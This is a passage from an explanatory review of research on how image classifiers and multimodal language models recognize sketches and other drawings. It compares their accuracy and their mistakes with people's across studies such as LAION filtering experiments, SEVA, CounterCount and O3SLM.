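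### How many drawings are enough?

In the mixed training sets, Mayilvahanan and colleagues replaced some natural images with renditions and kept the total at 57 million. Swapping in 13 million renditions more than doubled accuracy on cleaned renditions, to 40.78%, and lowered accuracy on cleaned photographs by less than a point. Swapping in another 3 million raised rendition accuracy by only 1.3 points.

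Far fewer than 13 million renditions may be enough. The random sample of LAION had only about 4.5 to 8 million by the classifiers' estimates, yet the model trained on it came within 1.2 points of the one trained on 13 million. The researchers suspect that the sample's many ambiguous images also helped, since some combine photographic and drawn elements.

They also varied the ratio of renditions to natural images at several training-set sizes to find the best balance between accuracy on photographs and accuracy on renditions. The paper's text puts the best ratio between 1:3 and 1:1, but a figure caption puts it between 1:1 and 3:1. Equal numbers fall within both ranges, but the conflict leaves it unclear whether it is safer to have more photographs or more renditions.

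Photographs also helped models recognize drawings. When the researchers added renditions to training sets of photographs, models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. But adding a small number of renditions still helped more than adding a much larger number of photographs.

### Would the result hold for larger models?

Some of what the model trained on LAION-Natural learned from photographs carried over to renditions. It named 17.81% of the cleaned renditions, while random guessing would get at most 0.5% on any of the test sets. These results make it too strong to say, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues do, that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion" of generalizing to new domains.

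Some of that 17.81% may come from renditions that the filter missed. If 2% of LAION-Natural is misclassified, as the validation figure suggests, it still contains about a million images that are not clearly natural, though many of these would be borderline cases.

Other features of the experiment could make photograph-trained models look worse than they are. The researchers did not check whether the filtered sets contained the same objects in the same proportions. DomainNet also includes classes such as angels, dragons and mermaids, which appear on the web mostly as art, so removing renditions removes most of what a model could learn about them in any medium. But these classes are too few to explain a drop of more than half, and ImageNet-R has none.

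Model size is a bigger uncertainty. OpenAI's CLIP model with the same small design scores 69.2% on ImageNet-R and 42.3% on ImageNet-Sketch, around 20 points below OpenAI's best CLIP model, although both learned from the same 400 million images. A larger model can evidently learn much more about drawings from the same data. It might also learn more about them from photographs alone, but these experiments did not include a larger model trained that way.

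Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their result to hold for larger datasets, because the ratio stayed near 0.4 on most rendition tests as they increased the training set from 4 million to 57 million images. This is a reasonable guess for CLIP's 400 million images, a further sevenfold increase after the fourteenfold increase they tested, but a weaker one for collections of several billion images.

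A later study, *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025), tested CLIP on a wider range of pictures from 33 datasets. Fine-tuning on ImageNet hurt CLIP more on datasets less like ImageNet. According to the paper, this is consistent with domain contamination. But fine-tuning can overwrite useful features, as it seems to have done on PACS, and that would hurt performance most on unfamiliar pictures even if CLIP had originally generalized to them.

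### Sketches of cats, photographs of dogs

If a model has seen photographs of cats and dogs, and sketches of cats, will it recognize a sketched dog? In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small CLIP models on chosen combinations of DomainNet's domains and classes. They also trained each model on a base collection of captioned images, mostly photographs, so it had seen photographs of every class. DomainNet has no captions, so the researchers wrote simple ones, such as "an image of a dog" or "a sketch of a dog".

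All models in the table were tested on the same sketches, from a chosen group of DomainNet classes. "Other styles" means DomainNet's clipart, infographics, paintings and quickdraw. The last column compares each score with the bottom row's, whose model had also trained on sketches of the test classes.

| Training images | Accuracy on sketches | Share of top score |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 19.5% | 44% |
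| Photographs, and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2% | 43% |
| Photographs, and sketches of objects outside the answer list | 27.1% | 61% |
| Photographs and other styles | 30.1% | 68% |
| Photographs, other styles, and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% | 63% |
| Photographs, other styles, and sketches of objects outside the answer list | 36.9% | 83% |
| Photographs, other styles, and sketches including the test classes | 44.3% | 100% |

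Adding the other styles raised accuracy by more than ten points without any pictures from DomainNet's sketch domain. But the sketches were hardly a new medium by then, because clipart and quickdraw also contain many line drawings.

A model whose training data included sketches of only some DomainNet classes did slightly worse than one whose data included no DomainNet sketches (28.1% against 30.1%). Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut. If every sketch in training shows a cat, a horse or another class from one group, the model may treat black lines on white as evidence for that group, and so mistake a sketched dog for a cat partly because it is a sketch.

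To test this, they replaced those sketches with drawings from ImageNet-Sketch of objects that were not among the possible answers. The model could still learn how sketches look, but the style no longer favoured any wrong answer on the list. Accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%. The shortcut is a plausible explanation, but the new drawings came from a different source, and their number or quality may explain some of the gain. With clipart as the test domain, seeing some of its classes made almost no difference (27.6% against 27.4%), so partial exposure isn't always harmful.

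Kempf and colleagues think their results may explain why deleting near-duplicates from LAION did so little damage. CLIP kept 89% of its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch after the deletions, because it could still learn from sketches of other things. In the DomainNet experiment, training on sketches of other things and on the other styles gave 83% of the top score. Photographs alone gave 44%, close to the 45% that CLIP kept when trained on LAION-Natural. The close match is partly luck, since the models and tests were different, but it makes the two LAION results easier to reconcile, because CLIP can recognize a sketched dog without having seen one if it has seen many other drawings.

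The general pattern was the same with other network designs and with three base collections, which ranged from about half a million to 10 million images. Ordinary classifiers also improved when they trained on more styles, but CLIP models still did better. Kempf and colleagues suggest that richer captions may be the reason. If so, language would matter more than Fang and colleagues found. Kempf's group lacked the computing power to repeat the experiments on a collection as large as LAION.

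Quickdraw was an exception to the pattern. A model trained on all the other styles, plus quickdraw drawings of some classes, correctly named 50.7% of the quickdraw test drawings from those classes, but 1.7% of those from classes it had seen only in other styles. With captions that never mentioned the style, accuracy on the classes it hadn't seen as quickdraws fell to 0.7%.

The researchers then compared which of the network's units mattered most for recognizing each class in each style. Quickdraw drawings shared fewer of these units with other pictures of the same class than the other styles did. The model may have learned the game's doodles as separate symbols, with little connection to its representations of the same objects in photographs and paintings.

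## Do models and people read the same drawing in the same way?

A model that has learned doodles as separate symbols could name as many of them as a person can but make mistakes on different ones. Suppose a person and a model each name 80 of the same 100 sketches correctly. They may both miss the 20 messiest drawings, or the person may miss those while the model misses 20 tidy ones with heavy shading. Accuracy is 80% in both cases, so testing whether the two read drawings alike requires comparing their mistakes picture by picture.

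### Counting shared mistakes

Two viewers who are usually right will agree on most pictures by luck alone. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore subtract the agreement that chance would produce. Their measure, error consistency, is:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of pictures on which the two viewers are both right or both wrong. The share to expect if their mistakes were unrelated is c_exp, which depends only on their accuracies, p₁ and p₂:

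c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

For two viewers who are each right 80% of the time, c_exp is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Each misses 20 sketches in 100, and κ depends on how many of the same sketches both miss.

| Mistakes in common | Both right or both wrong | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 1 |
| 12 | 84% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 68% | 0 |
| 0 | 60% | −0.25 |

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that two equally accurate viewers would have a κ of 0.5 if one copied the other's successes and failures on half the pictures and responded independently to the rest.

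κ cannot reach 1 when two viewers differ in accuracy. A person who is right 90% of the time makes 10 mistakes in 100, so a model that makes 50 can share at most 10 mistakes with that person. Even if it shares all 10, κ is only 0.2. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the maximum κ is 0.62. A low κ can therefore mean that one viewer is more accurate than the other.

The measure also doesn't distinguish between wrong answers. If a person calls a drawn cat a dog and a network calls it a truck, they count as agreeing.

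In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 networks trained on ImageNet. On 160 outline pictures that an edge detector had made from photographs, the networks' consistency with people was close to zero. On the cue-conflict pictures, such as the cat with elephant skin, consistency (κ) was 0.33 between people, 0.07 between ResNet-50 and people, and 0.71 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the brain's visual areas.

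### Sketches and repainted photographs

By 2021, some models had been trained on far more pictures. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 kinds of altered picture. Seven people each saw 800 drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, and five each saw 800 repainted photographs from Stylized-ImageNet. As in the cue-conflict test, each picture appeared for a fifth of a second and people chose from 16 categories.

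Most models, whatever their design, failed on largely the same sketches, and people failed on different ones. The exceptions were some of the models with the most training data, especially CLIP and a network trained on 940 million images. Their mistakes were nearly as consistent with people's as one person's were with another's.

The repainted photographs gave a different result. They belong to a group of 12 tests on which the best models were more accurate than people. On these tests, a large gap in error consistency remained, and the more accurate models' mistakes were no more human-like than those of less accurate models.

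Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks pick up the same shortcuts when they learn from the same pictures. To check, they compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with four other networks.

| Compared with ResNet-50 | κ, sketches | κ, repainted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, trained on the same photographs | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Small vision transformer, trained on the same photographs | 0.67 | 0.43 |
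| ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| BagNet limited to squares 9 pixels wide | 0.31 | 0.17 |

The vision transformer, which applies the transformer design to patches of a picture, shared more mistakes with ResNet-50 than did a second ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs. That supports the suspicion about shortcuts, but the κ of 0.09 makes the effect look larger than it is. The second ResNet-50 was probably much more accurate on repainted photographs because it had trained on them, and this difference in accuracy lowers the highest κ the two ResNets could reach.

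Averages over all 17 tests show how loosely accuracy and human-like mistakes go together.

| Model | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| Large vision transformer, trained on ImageNet | 70.6% | 0.222 |
| CLIP | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| EfficientNet-L2, trained partly on unlabelled pictures | 82.9% | 0.169 |

CLIP and the large vision transformer are almost equally accurate, but CLIP's mistakes are more like people's. EfficientNet-L2 is the most accurate and the least human-like, partly because it outperformed people by a wide margin when they saw each picture only for an instant.

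The ceiling on κ also makes the sketch results harder to interpret. Sketches belong to a group of five tests on which people did better than the models, and in that group a model's accuracy predicted its error consistency almost perfectly. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that more robust models make more human-like errors on these tests. But when people are more accurate than a model, any gain in the model's accuracy raises the highest κ it can reach, so some of CLIP's resemblance to people may only reflect its higher accuracy.

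Klein and colleagues reanalysed the 2021 data by resampling the trials to see how much each value varied. People were still more consistent with one another than models were with people. The differences between models were less certain, because each model's range of likely values overlapped with its neighbours' in the ranking. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 pictures per viewer and an accuracy of around 75%, which leaves enough mistakes to compare.

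CLIP's near-human pattern of errors on the mostly careful drawings in ImageNet-Sketch may also not extend to hasty sketches with wrong proportions.

### Drawings made in 4 to 32 seconds

The sketches in SEVA, which Mukherjee and colleagues collected in 2023, vary in how much they leave out. There are 89,797 of them, showing 128 kinds of object, such as lions, banjos and cars. The 5,563 people who drew them saw a colour photograph and the object's name, and had to draw a recognizable object of that kind without copying the one in the photograph. Nine in ten used a mouse or trackpad. Each person had one time limit for all their drawings, either 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds, and shorter limits led to fewer strokes.

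Another 1,709 people, some of whom had also drawn, named a subset of 8,192 sketches. They typed an answer and picked from 1,854 permitted names, with up to five guesses per sketch. The researchers collected at least 12 judgements of each sketch, then pooled the answers for each object and time limit, such as all the answers to lions drawn in four seconds. They calculated three scores from each pool:

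- Accuracy is the share of answers that give the right name.
- Spread is the entropy of the answers, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers that went to each name. It is zero if everyone gives the same name and rises as the answers scatter.
- Closeness in meaning shows whether the common answers are related to the right one. It runs from 0 to 1 and is about 0.5 if all names are equally common.

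| Time limit | Accuracy | Spread | Closeness in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 3.1% | 1.958 | 0.628 |
| 8 seconds | 8.2% | 1.814 | 0.701 |
| 16 seconds | 13.9% | 1.690 | 0.750 |
| 32 seconds | 19.9% | 1.555 | 0.787 |

Even the 32-second accuracy is far below the 73.1% that people reached on TU-Berlin. The scoring accounts for some of the difference. The list of names is more than seven times as long as TU-Berlin's, and the pools include second and third guesses. A viewer who typed "lion", "tiger" and "dog" for a drawing of a lion would add one right answer and two wrong ones. The trend over the four rows is more informative than any single percentage.

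### Seventeen models on the same sketches

Mukherjee and colleagues tested 17 models on these sketches. Most were trained only on ImageNet, but CLIP and a few others were trained on much larger collections. For each model, the researchers trained a simple classifier to name the sketches using features from a late layer. They trained it on four-fifths of the sketches at a time and tested it on the rest.

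The test therefore measures whether the features contain enough information to tell drawn objects apart with the help of labelled sketches, not whether a model can go from photographs to drawings without that help. A model may have this information without using it, as VGG-16 does, so it could do well on this test and still fail on ImageNet-Sketch.

It also gave the models an easier choice. Their classifiers were trained on only the 128 objects in the collection and always answered with one of them, while people chose from all 1,854 names. The researchers therefore checked whether a model did well and badly on the same kinds of sketch as people, instead of comparing raw accuracy. For instance, both might succeed on 16-second sketches of banjos and fail on 4-second sketches of lions.

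As sketches became more detailed, both models and people recognized them more accurately, gave less varied answers, and made mistakes that were closer in meaning to the right answer. Over the same increase in drawing time, the models' accuracy rose about one and a half times as much as people's, but the variety of the models' answers fell only about a fifth as much.

Some of that difference may come from the method. At least a dozen people judged each sketch, so the spread in their answers includes disagreements between individuals, which a single model can't show. The different lists of answers could also contribute.

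On all three scores, even the best-matched model agreed with people much less than one group of people agreed with another. CLIP was among the most accurate models and the most like people. Models that matched people's accuracy well also tended to match the spread of their answers, though the two rankings were not identical. Models did not differ reliably in how well they matched people on closeness in meaning.

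A similar gap appears when the task is to match parts rather than name the whole object. *Learning Dense Correspondences between Photos and Sketches* (2023) compared where people and models placed matching points on photographs and sketches. The better models tended to agree with one another, but they shared biases that people did not have.

### What a program leaves out

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested CLIPasso, a program that draws a photograph by adjusting a fixed number of curved strokes until CLIP's internal numbers for the drawing are close to those for the photograph. They had it draw all 2,048 photographs that people had drawn from, with 4, 8, 16 and 32 strokes, and asked 1,481 people to name what the drawings showed.

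Viewers recognized the program's drawings about as often as the human ones, for each object and at each level of detail. With 32 strokes, the names they gave were also much like those they had given to people's 32-second sketches. With fewer strokes, viewers interpreted the program's drawings differently from people's, even when they named both correctly about equally often.

One explanation is that CLIP prioritizes different features than people do. But the instructions also differed. People had to convey the kind of object, while the program had to match a particular photograph. The limits differed too, because people had four seconds and the program had four strokes. Someone in a hurry might spend the time on a lion's mane, whereas the program can place its four strokes anywhere.

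### A fish made from an ellipse and a triangle

In the third experiment of *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026) used 24 items, including a runner, a giraffe, a cherry and a key. Each appeared as a colour photograph, a contour drawing and a figure built from at most ten lines, ellipses, triangles and rectangles. The researchers made the contour drawings by simplifying an edge detector's output by hand. The geometric figures do more than leave out lines, since hardly any of the lines they contain follow the object's real outline.

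For each photograph, the researchers measured the distance between the network's features for the photograph and for each of the 24 geometric figures, then ranked the figures from nearest to farthest. The correct figure had a rank of 1 if it was nearest, and random ordering would give it an average rank of 12.5. The researchers did the same from photographs to contour drawings and from contour drawings to geometric figures. These comparisons used only distances between features, so the networks did not have to name anything.

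The best network, a version of DINOv3, reached an average rank of 2.2, which is far better than chance. DINOv3 is a successor to DINOv2 and also trains without labels or captions. But very different results can produce the same average. A network would score about 2.2 if it recognized most of the figures, putting the right one first for 20 items and eighth for the other four. It would also score about 2.2 if it recognized none of them but put the right one second for 19 items and third for five.

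The average also includes easier pairings. In the two networks that Pajot and colleagues show in detail, photographs were linked less strongly to geometric figures than to contour drawings.

Pajot and colleagues did not test people on the ranking task. They assigned people a rank of 1 because the drawings are easy to recognize. This has some support, since ten adults had named a larger set of figures beforehand and the researchers kept only those with more than 90% correct answers. But that selection also favored people. A person who can name a simplified giraffe would surely match it to a photograph of one. If asked about resemblance, however, which is closer to what the networks' distances measure, the same person might judge the figure of the runner to be more like some other photograph. A human score on the same matching task would make the gap between people and networks easier to interpret.

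The researchers also tried to find out why some networks did better. In their first two experiments, on abstract shapes such as quadrilaterals, the number of training images was the best predictor of similarity to people, while in the third the best predictor was the training method. DINO's method did best, followed by CLIP's, and training on labelled categories came last.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to the training method, because networks trained on labels had mostly learned from the smaller collections (the correlation between label training and collection size was −0.69). A second analysis, which allowed for differences between training methods, still found that larger collections helped. But larger collections are probably also more varied, and they may contain geometric cartoons much like the test figures. Pajot and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check two billion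 images for such cartoons. Retraining one network on equal-sized collections with and without these cartoons, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with renditions, would separate these causes better than comparing finished models.

### What disappears first

Pooling SEVA's four time limits would give people an accuracy of about 11%, which matches none of the individual conditions. Between the 4-second and 32-second sketches, their accuracy rose more than sixfold. Closeness in meaning started well above its neutral value of 0.5, and its margin over that value only roughly doubled. So a drawing that almost nobody can name may still suggest roughly the right kind of thing. The extra seconds seem to have gone largely into details, such as a lion's mane, that distinguish an object from similar ones.

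A model with the same 3% accuracy on 4-second sketches could be guessing wildly, and accuracy alone would not distinguish it from a viewer who answers "tiger".

The ranking of models can also change with difficulty. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) regrouped the pictures from the 2021 experiments by how far each alteration had lowered people's accuracy. They combined error consistency with a measure of how often two viewers give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. After mild alterations, the mistakes of convolutional networks were more like people's than those of vision transformers. After severe ones, the order was reversed. CLIP and similar models did well at both levels. An average over all levels would have hidden the reversal. It may not occur with sketches, because the pictures were mostly photographs with noise, blur or low contrast.

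Xu and colleagues leave out the alterations that reduced people to guessing, because mistakes made by guessing are not evidence of how people see. People did better than chance on SEVA's 4-second sketches. They were right 3.1% of the time, whereas random guessing among 1,854 names would be right about 0.05% of the time.

A model could also recognize very sparse sketches better than people do. Suppose its accuracy hardly fell when the time limit for drawing dropped from 32 seconds to 4, while people could no longer recognize the objects. The model might have found real information about the object that people overlook, or its classifier might have learned how the people who made these sketches usually start drawing a banjo, for example. Training the last layer on photographs alone, then testing it on sketches from all four time limits, would help distinguish these explanations, because photographs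 don't reflect anyone's drawing habits.

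## What do multimodal language models understand in a sketch?

The models in most of the earlier tests could only pick a name from a list. A multimodal language model, which takes images as well as text and responds in words, can also answer questions about a drawn cat, such as how many legs it has, where its tail is and which parts the artist left out. Its answers could reveal much more than a single label about how it interprets the drawing, but they are also easier to guess, because anyone who hears the word "cat" can answer "four legs" without looking.

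LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that appears in several of these tests, has a typical design. CLIP's image network cuts the picture into small patches and turns each one into a list of numbers. A small network called a connector converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the patches and the question as one sequence and generates its answer piece by piece, using whatever it learned about cats from text.

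### Four legs, whatever the picture shows

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) measured this kind of guessing with 554 pairs of realistic images. One image in each pair was normal, and the other showed something with an unusual number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the normal images but 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In about three-quarters of their mistakes on altered images, the models gave the usual number. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, so the models were probably recognizing the animal in the picture and then answering from general knowledge.

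When the researchers removed a part, the models still gave the usual number of parts about two-thirds of the time, compared with 22–36% when the researchers added parts. The images were not sketches, but the result may matter for sketches because they often lack parts. A model that treated sketches the same way would often say that a cat drawn with three legs had four.

Models from 2026 still had this problem. With its reasoning switched off, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 scored 96.9% on normal images and 47.5% on altered ones. Letting four open models reason before answering raised their accuracy on altered images by only 3.8 points on average. An earlier test, *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), found 2.12% accuracy when five models counted the legs of animals with an extra leg, but it used different pictures and questions.

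### Which parts did the artist draw?

Park and colleagues used the CommonSketch collection to test whether models could tell which parts were missing from real sketches. Twelve volunteers, none of them art majors, made 23,100 drawings of 300 kinds of object, with 60 to 80 seconds for each drawing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, proposed the parts that people usually draw, such as a zebra's ears, stripes and nostrils. The researchers removed invisible parts such as the heart, and annotators marked each of the rest as present or absent in each sketch. Fur and feathers counted as present only if the volunteer had drawn strokes for them, so a model that reported fur on a smooth outline would be wrong.

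The table shows how nine models did on the same task. The middle column is calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy that Park and colleagues report.

| Model | Drawn parts it found | Missing parts it reported as present | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | about 10% | 85.5% |
| Molmo | 95% | about 44% | 81.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 78% | about 16% | 80.2% |
| InternVL3 | 89% | about 39% | 78.9% |
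| mPLUG-Owl3 | 69% | about 16% | 73.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 82% | about 50% | 70.6% |
| BLIP | 76% | about 50% | 66.6% |
| PaliGemma2 | 81% | about 71% | 62.4% |
| SmolVLM | 35% | about 15% | 52.6% |

The same calculation implies that about 64% of the listed parts were present, so a program that always answered "present" would beat the last two models. Molmo found nearly every drawn part but also reported almost half of the missing ones as present. Some of these false reports may come from the question format. LLaVA and BLIP answered a separate yes-or-no question about each part, and Alzahrani and colleagues avoided such questions because models tend to answer yes.

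GPT-4o had an advantage in this comparison. It wrote a caption for every sketch, and if the caption did not name the class, the researchers discarded the sketch and had it redrawn. A cat that any person would recognize but GPT-4o called a fox would therefore be missing from the collection. This rule favours drawings that models can recognize, which may help explain why zero-shot classifiers gave the correct name an average probability of 0.86 on CommonSketch, compared with 0.62 on TU-Berlin.

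### A score for saying much with little

Park and colleagues also used the lists of parts in a score called SEA, which rewards sketches that are recognizable from few parts. It depends on v, the share of the listed parts that a multimodal model finds in the sketch, and P, the probability that a zero-shot classifier gives to the correct name:

SEA = tanh(2.2 × (reward − penalty))

The reward rises with P and falls as the sketch includes more parts. It is negative when v is larger than P. The penalty rises as P falls, and rises further if a hard-to-recognize sketch has many parts. The score lies between −1 and 1.

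Three drawings of a baseball show the effect:

| Share of parts (v) | Probability of "baseball" (P) | SEA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.06 | −0.87 |
| 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.66 |

The third drawing is slightly easier to recognize than the second but scores lower because it has more parts. A perfectly recognizable sketch with every part would score about zero, so a low SEA doesn't mean that a drawing is bad or that a model failed to understand it.

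When 27 people checked the score's rankings, they agreed with 88% of them. But they saw the sketches already arranged in SEA's order, which probably encouraged them to agree.

### Counting and finding a sketched object

A sketch can also be part of the question. In *O3SLM*, Gupta, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2025) gave models a sketch and a photograph and asked them to count the objects of the sketched kind in the photograph or draw boxes around them. A model has to work out what the sketch shows and then find that kind of object in the photograph.

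They trained their own model, O3SLM, starting from LLaVA-1.5. For the first stage, they used a program to turn objects in photographs into sketches, then combined the sketches with the photographs and written descriptions to make 600,000 examples. The second stage used 215,000 examples of specific tasks, including free-hand sketches from Quick, Draw! and Sketchy. The counting scores below are averages over four sources of sketches.

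| Model | Photographs with several kinds of object | Photographs with mostly one kind |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12.1% | 16.0% |
| Molmo-7B | 12.0% | 30.3% |
| GPT-4o | 16.4% | 33.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17.0% | 32.5% |
| O3SLM-7B | 31.3% | 43.5% |

The first column is the better test of whether a model uses the sketch, because a model shown a photograph of only sheep can work out what to count without it. O3SLM also did better than LLaVA on TU-Berlin sketches, which it had not trained on, scoring 30.2% to LLaVA's 10.5% with the more varied photographs.

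In a test of matching sketches to photographs, with 100 photographs to choose from, O3SLM-7B's first choice showed the right kind of object 65% of the time, compared with 11% for LLaVA and the 5% expected from random guessing.

Comparing word prompts with sketch prompts helps separate how well a model understands a sketch from how accurately it draws boxes around objects. When asked to locate objects, the larger LLaVA scored 13.4% when the researchers named the object in words, but only 2.8–4.2% when they showed a sketch. After training, it scored 21.0% with words and 14.6–21.3% with sketches. Training had made the model better at drawing boxes in general, and had also removed most of the disadvantage of working from a sketch.

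Gupta and colleagues give examples of question answering but no score for it. In one example, the model identified a sketch of a wine glass, found the glasses in the photograph and added that they held red wine. They say the training lowered performance on ordinary photograph tasks by less than 5%, but the larger model's scores fell by about 7% on two of the tests they report.

The baselines in the table date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models do much better on a related task. *Sketch-Omni* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked models to draw a box around the particular object in a photograph that someone had sketched from memory. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model without special training on sketches, had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 81.8 out of 100. The Sketch-Omni model, which had such training, scored 91.4. When the photograph contained several objects of the same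 kind, the scores were 63.1 and 80.3.

Sketch-Omni's base model scored only 4.0, mainly because it rarely answered questions with two images. Some of the low baseline scores in the O3SLM study could have a similar cause, since a model may recognize a sketched sheep but fail to use the sketch as a query.

Qwen3-VL was less precise at locating objects within a sketch. It scored 75.3 when its box had to overlap the correct one by half, but 23.0 when the required overlap was 90%. Sketch-Omni's score fell less, from 86.7 to 65.7.

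### Body first, handle later

People usually draw a cup's body before its handle. *What Sketches Tell Us about LVLMs* (Utintu, Bourouis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models could infer such drawing orders. The researchers gave each model a finished sketch, the object's name and a shuffled list of its parts, and asked in what order someone had drawn them. One measure was how often two parts came in the same order in the model's answer as in the real drawing. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.88 and GPT-5 nano 0.81, while LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 0.46, no better than a random order. Most models' answers matched human drawing order more closely for objects that people draw in a consistent order, such as suitcases, than for pigs or angels.

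To check whether these scores show that the models can work out how a sketch came about, the researchers repeated the test on two models without showing them the sketch.

| What the model received with the name and parts | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The real sketch | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| A blank canvas | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| No image | 0.83 | 0.51 |

They also substituted a sketch of a different kind of object. None of the 18 comparisons favoured the real sketch, across both models, all three controls and three measures of agreement. One significantly favoured having no image, but one such result in 18 could easily be chance.

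Utintu and colleagues conclude that knowledge of drawing order is in the language model. The evidence comes mostly from Qwen, because LLaVA performed at chance even with the sketch. In another test, Qwen had to choose which of two drawing orders belonged to a particular sketch, and it did no better than chance with or without the sketch. But people might not do much better, since a finished drawing of a cup gives few clues about whether the handle was drawn first. A model that fails this test could still be good at recognizing the handle.

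### Where a model looks for the handle

Questions about location depend more on the picture. Utintu and colleagues asked five open models where a named part was and examined their attention, the weights that control how much each patch of the picture affects the answer. A model has hundreds of attention units, called heads. The researchers selected three that put a lot of weight on the image, concentrated in a small area, and combined these heads' weights into a map.

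In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the peak of the map fell on the correct part in 46% of tests on object sketches. In scene sketches, where the target was a whole object, it fell on the target 61% of the time. CLIPSeg, a program trained to mark named things in pictures, scored 56% and 67%. The maps matched the parts' outlines only roughly. In 73% of the object tests, the overlap between the highlighted area and the real part was at least a tenth of the total area they covered, but it was at least half in only 6%.

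A smaller experiment compared colour photographs, grey photographs and three increasingly sparse kinds of sketch. As the pictures lost detail, the model's attention landed on the correct part less often but stayed almost as concentrated. Concentrated attention therefore doesn't mean that the model has found the part.

LLaVA-1.5-13B's answers also contained some information about location. They correctly placed a part on the left or right of a sketch 70.1% of the time, compared with 58.6% for always choosing the more common side. Switching off the three heads reduced the model's confidence in the correct side but barely changed its accuracy. Switching off three other heads in the same layers affected its confidence much less.

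When the researchers asked about parts that were not in the drawing, the model never pointed out that they were missing. For example, it placed an aeroplane's "bell" at the top of the wing. The question implies that the part exists, which makes this mistake more likely. *ProactiveBench* (2026) includes a test of unfinished drawings. It shows the model the first stroke of a Quick, Draw! sketch and lets it decline to answer or ask for more detail instead of naming the object.

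### The newest models

None of these sketch tests used the strongest models of late 2026. Utintu and colleagues tested the smallest versions of three commercial models from 2025 and measured attention in older open models. Newer models may not have the same failures on missing parts and sparse sketches.

In *Studying Comics at Scale with Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrara (2026) had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, follow written rules to record who speaks and what roles characters play in American comics and Japanese manga. To check the results, a second coder judged some characters from the drawings without seeing their names, which guards against guessing from the name. Ferrara reports that in 2025, general multimodal models did little better than chance at choosing the panel that completes a comic strip.

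For paintings, *Does AI See like Art Historians?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 correctly named the style of 69% of early modern works. But recognizing a painting's style is a different skill from recognizing the objects in it, so GPT-5.4's results on the stray renditions in ImageNet are more relevant.

In *PainterBench*, Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026) tested models on making sketches instead of interpreting them. They had 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra, turn a given shape into an original line drawing. People rated the models' drawings less recognizable than human ones (0.45 against 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1) but more creative. The instruction to be original may have made the models' drawings less recognizable.
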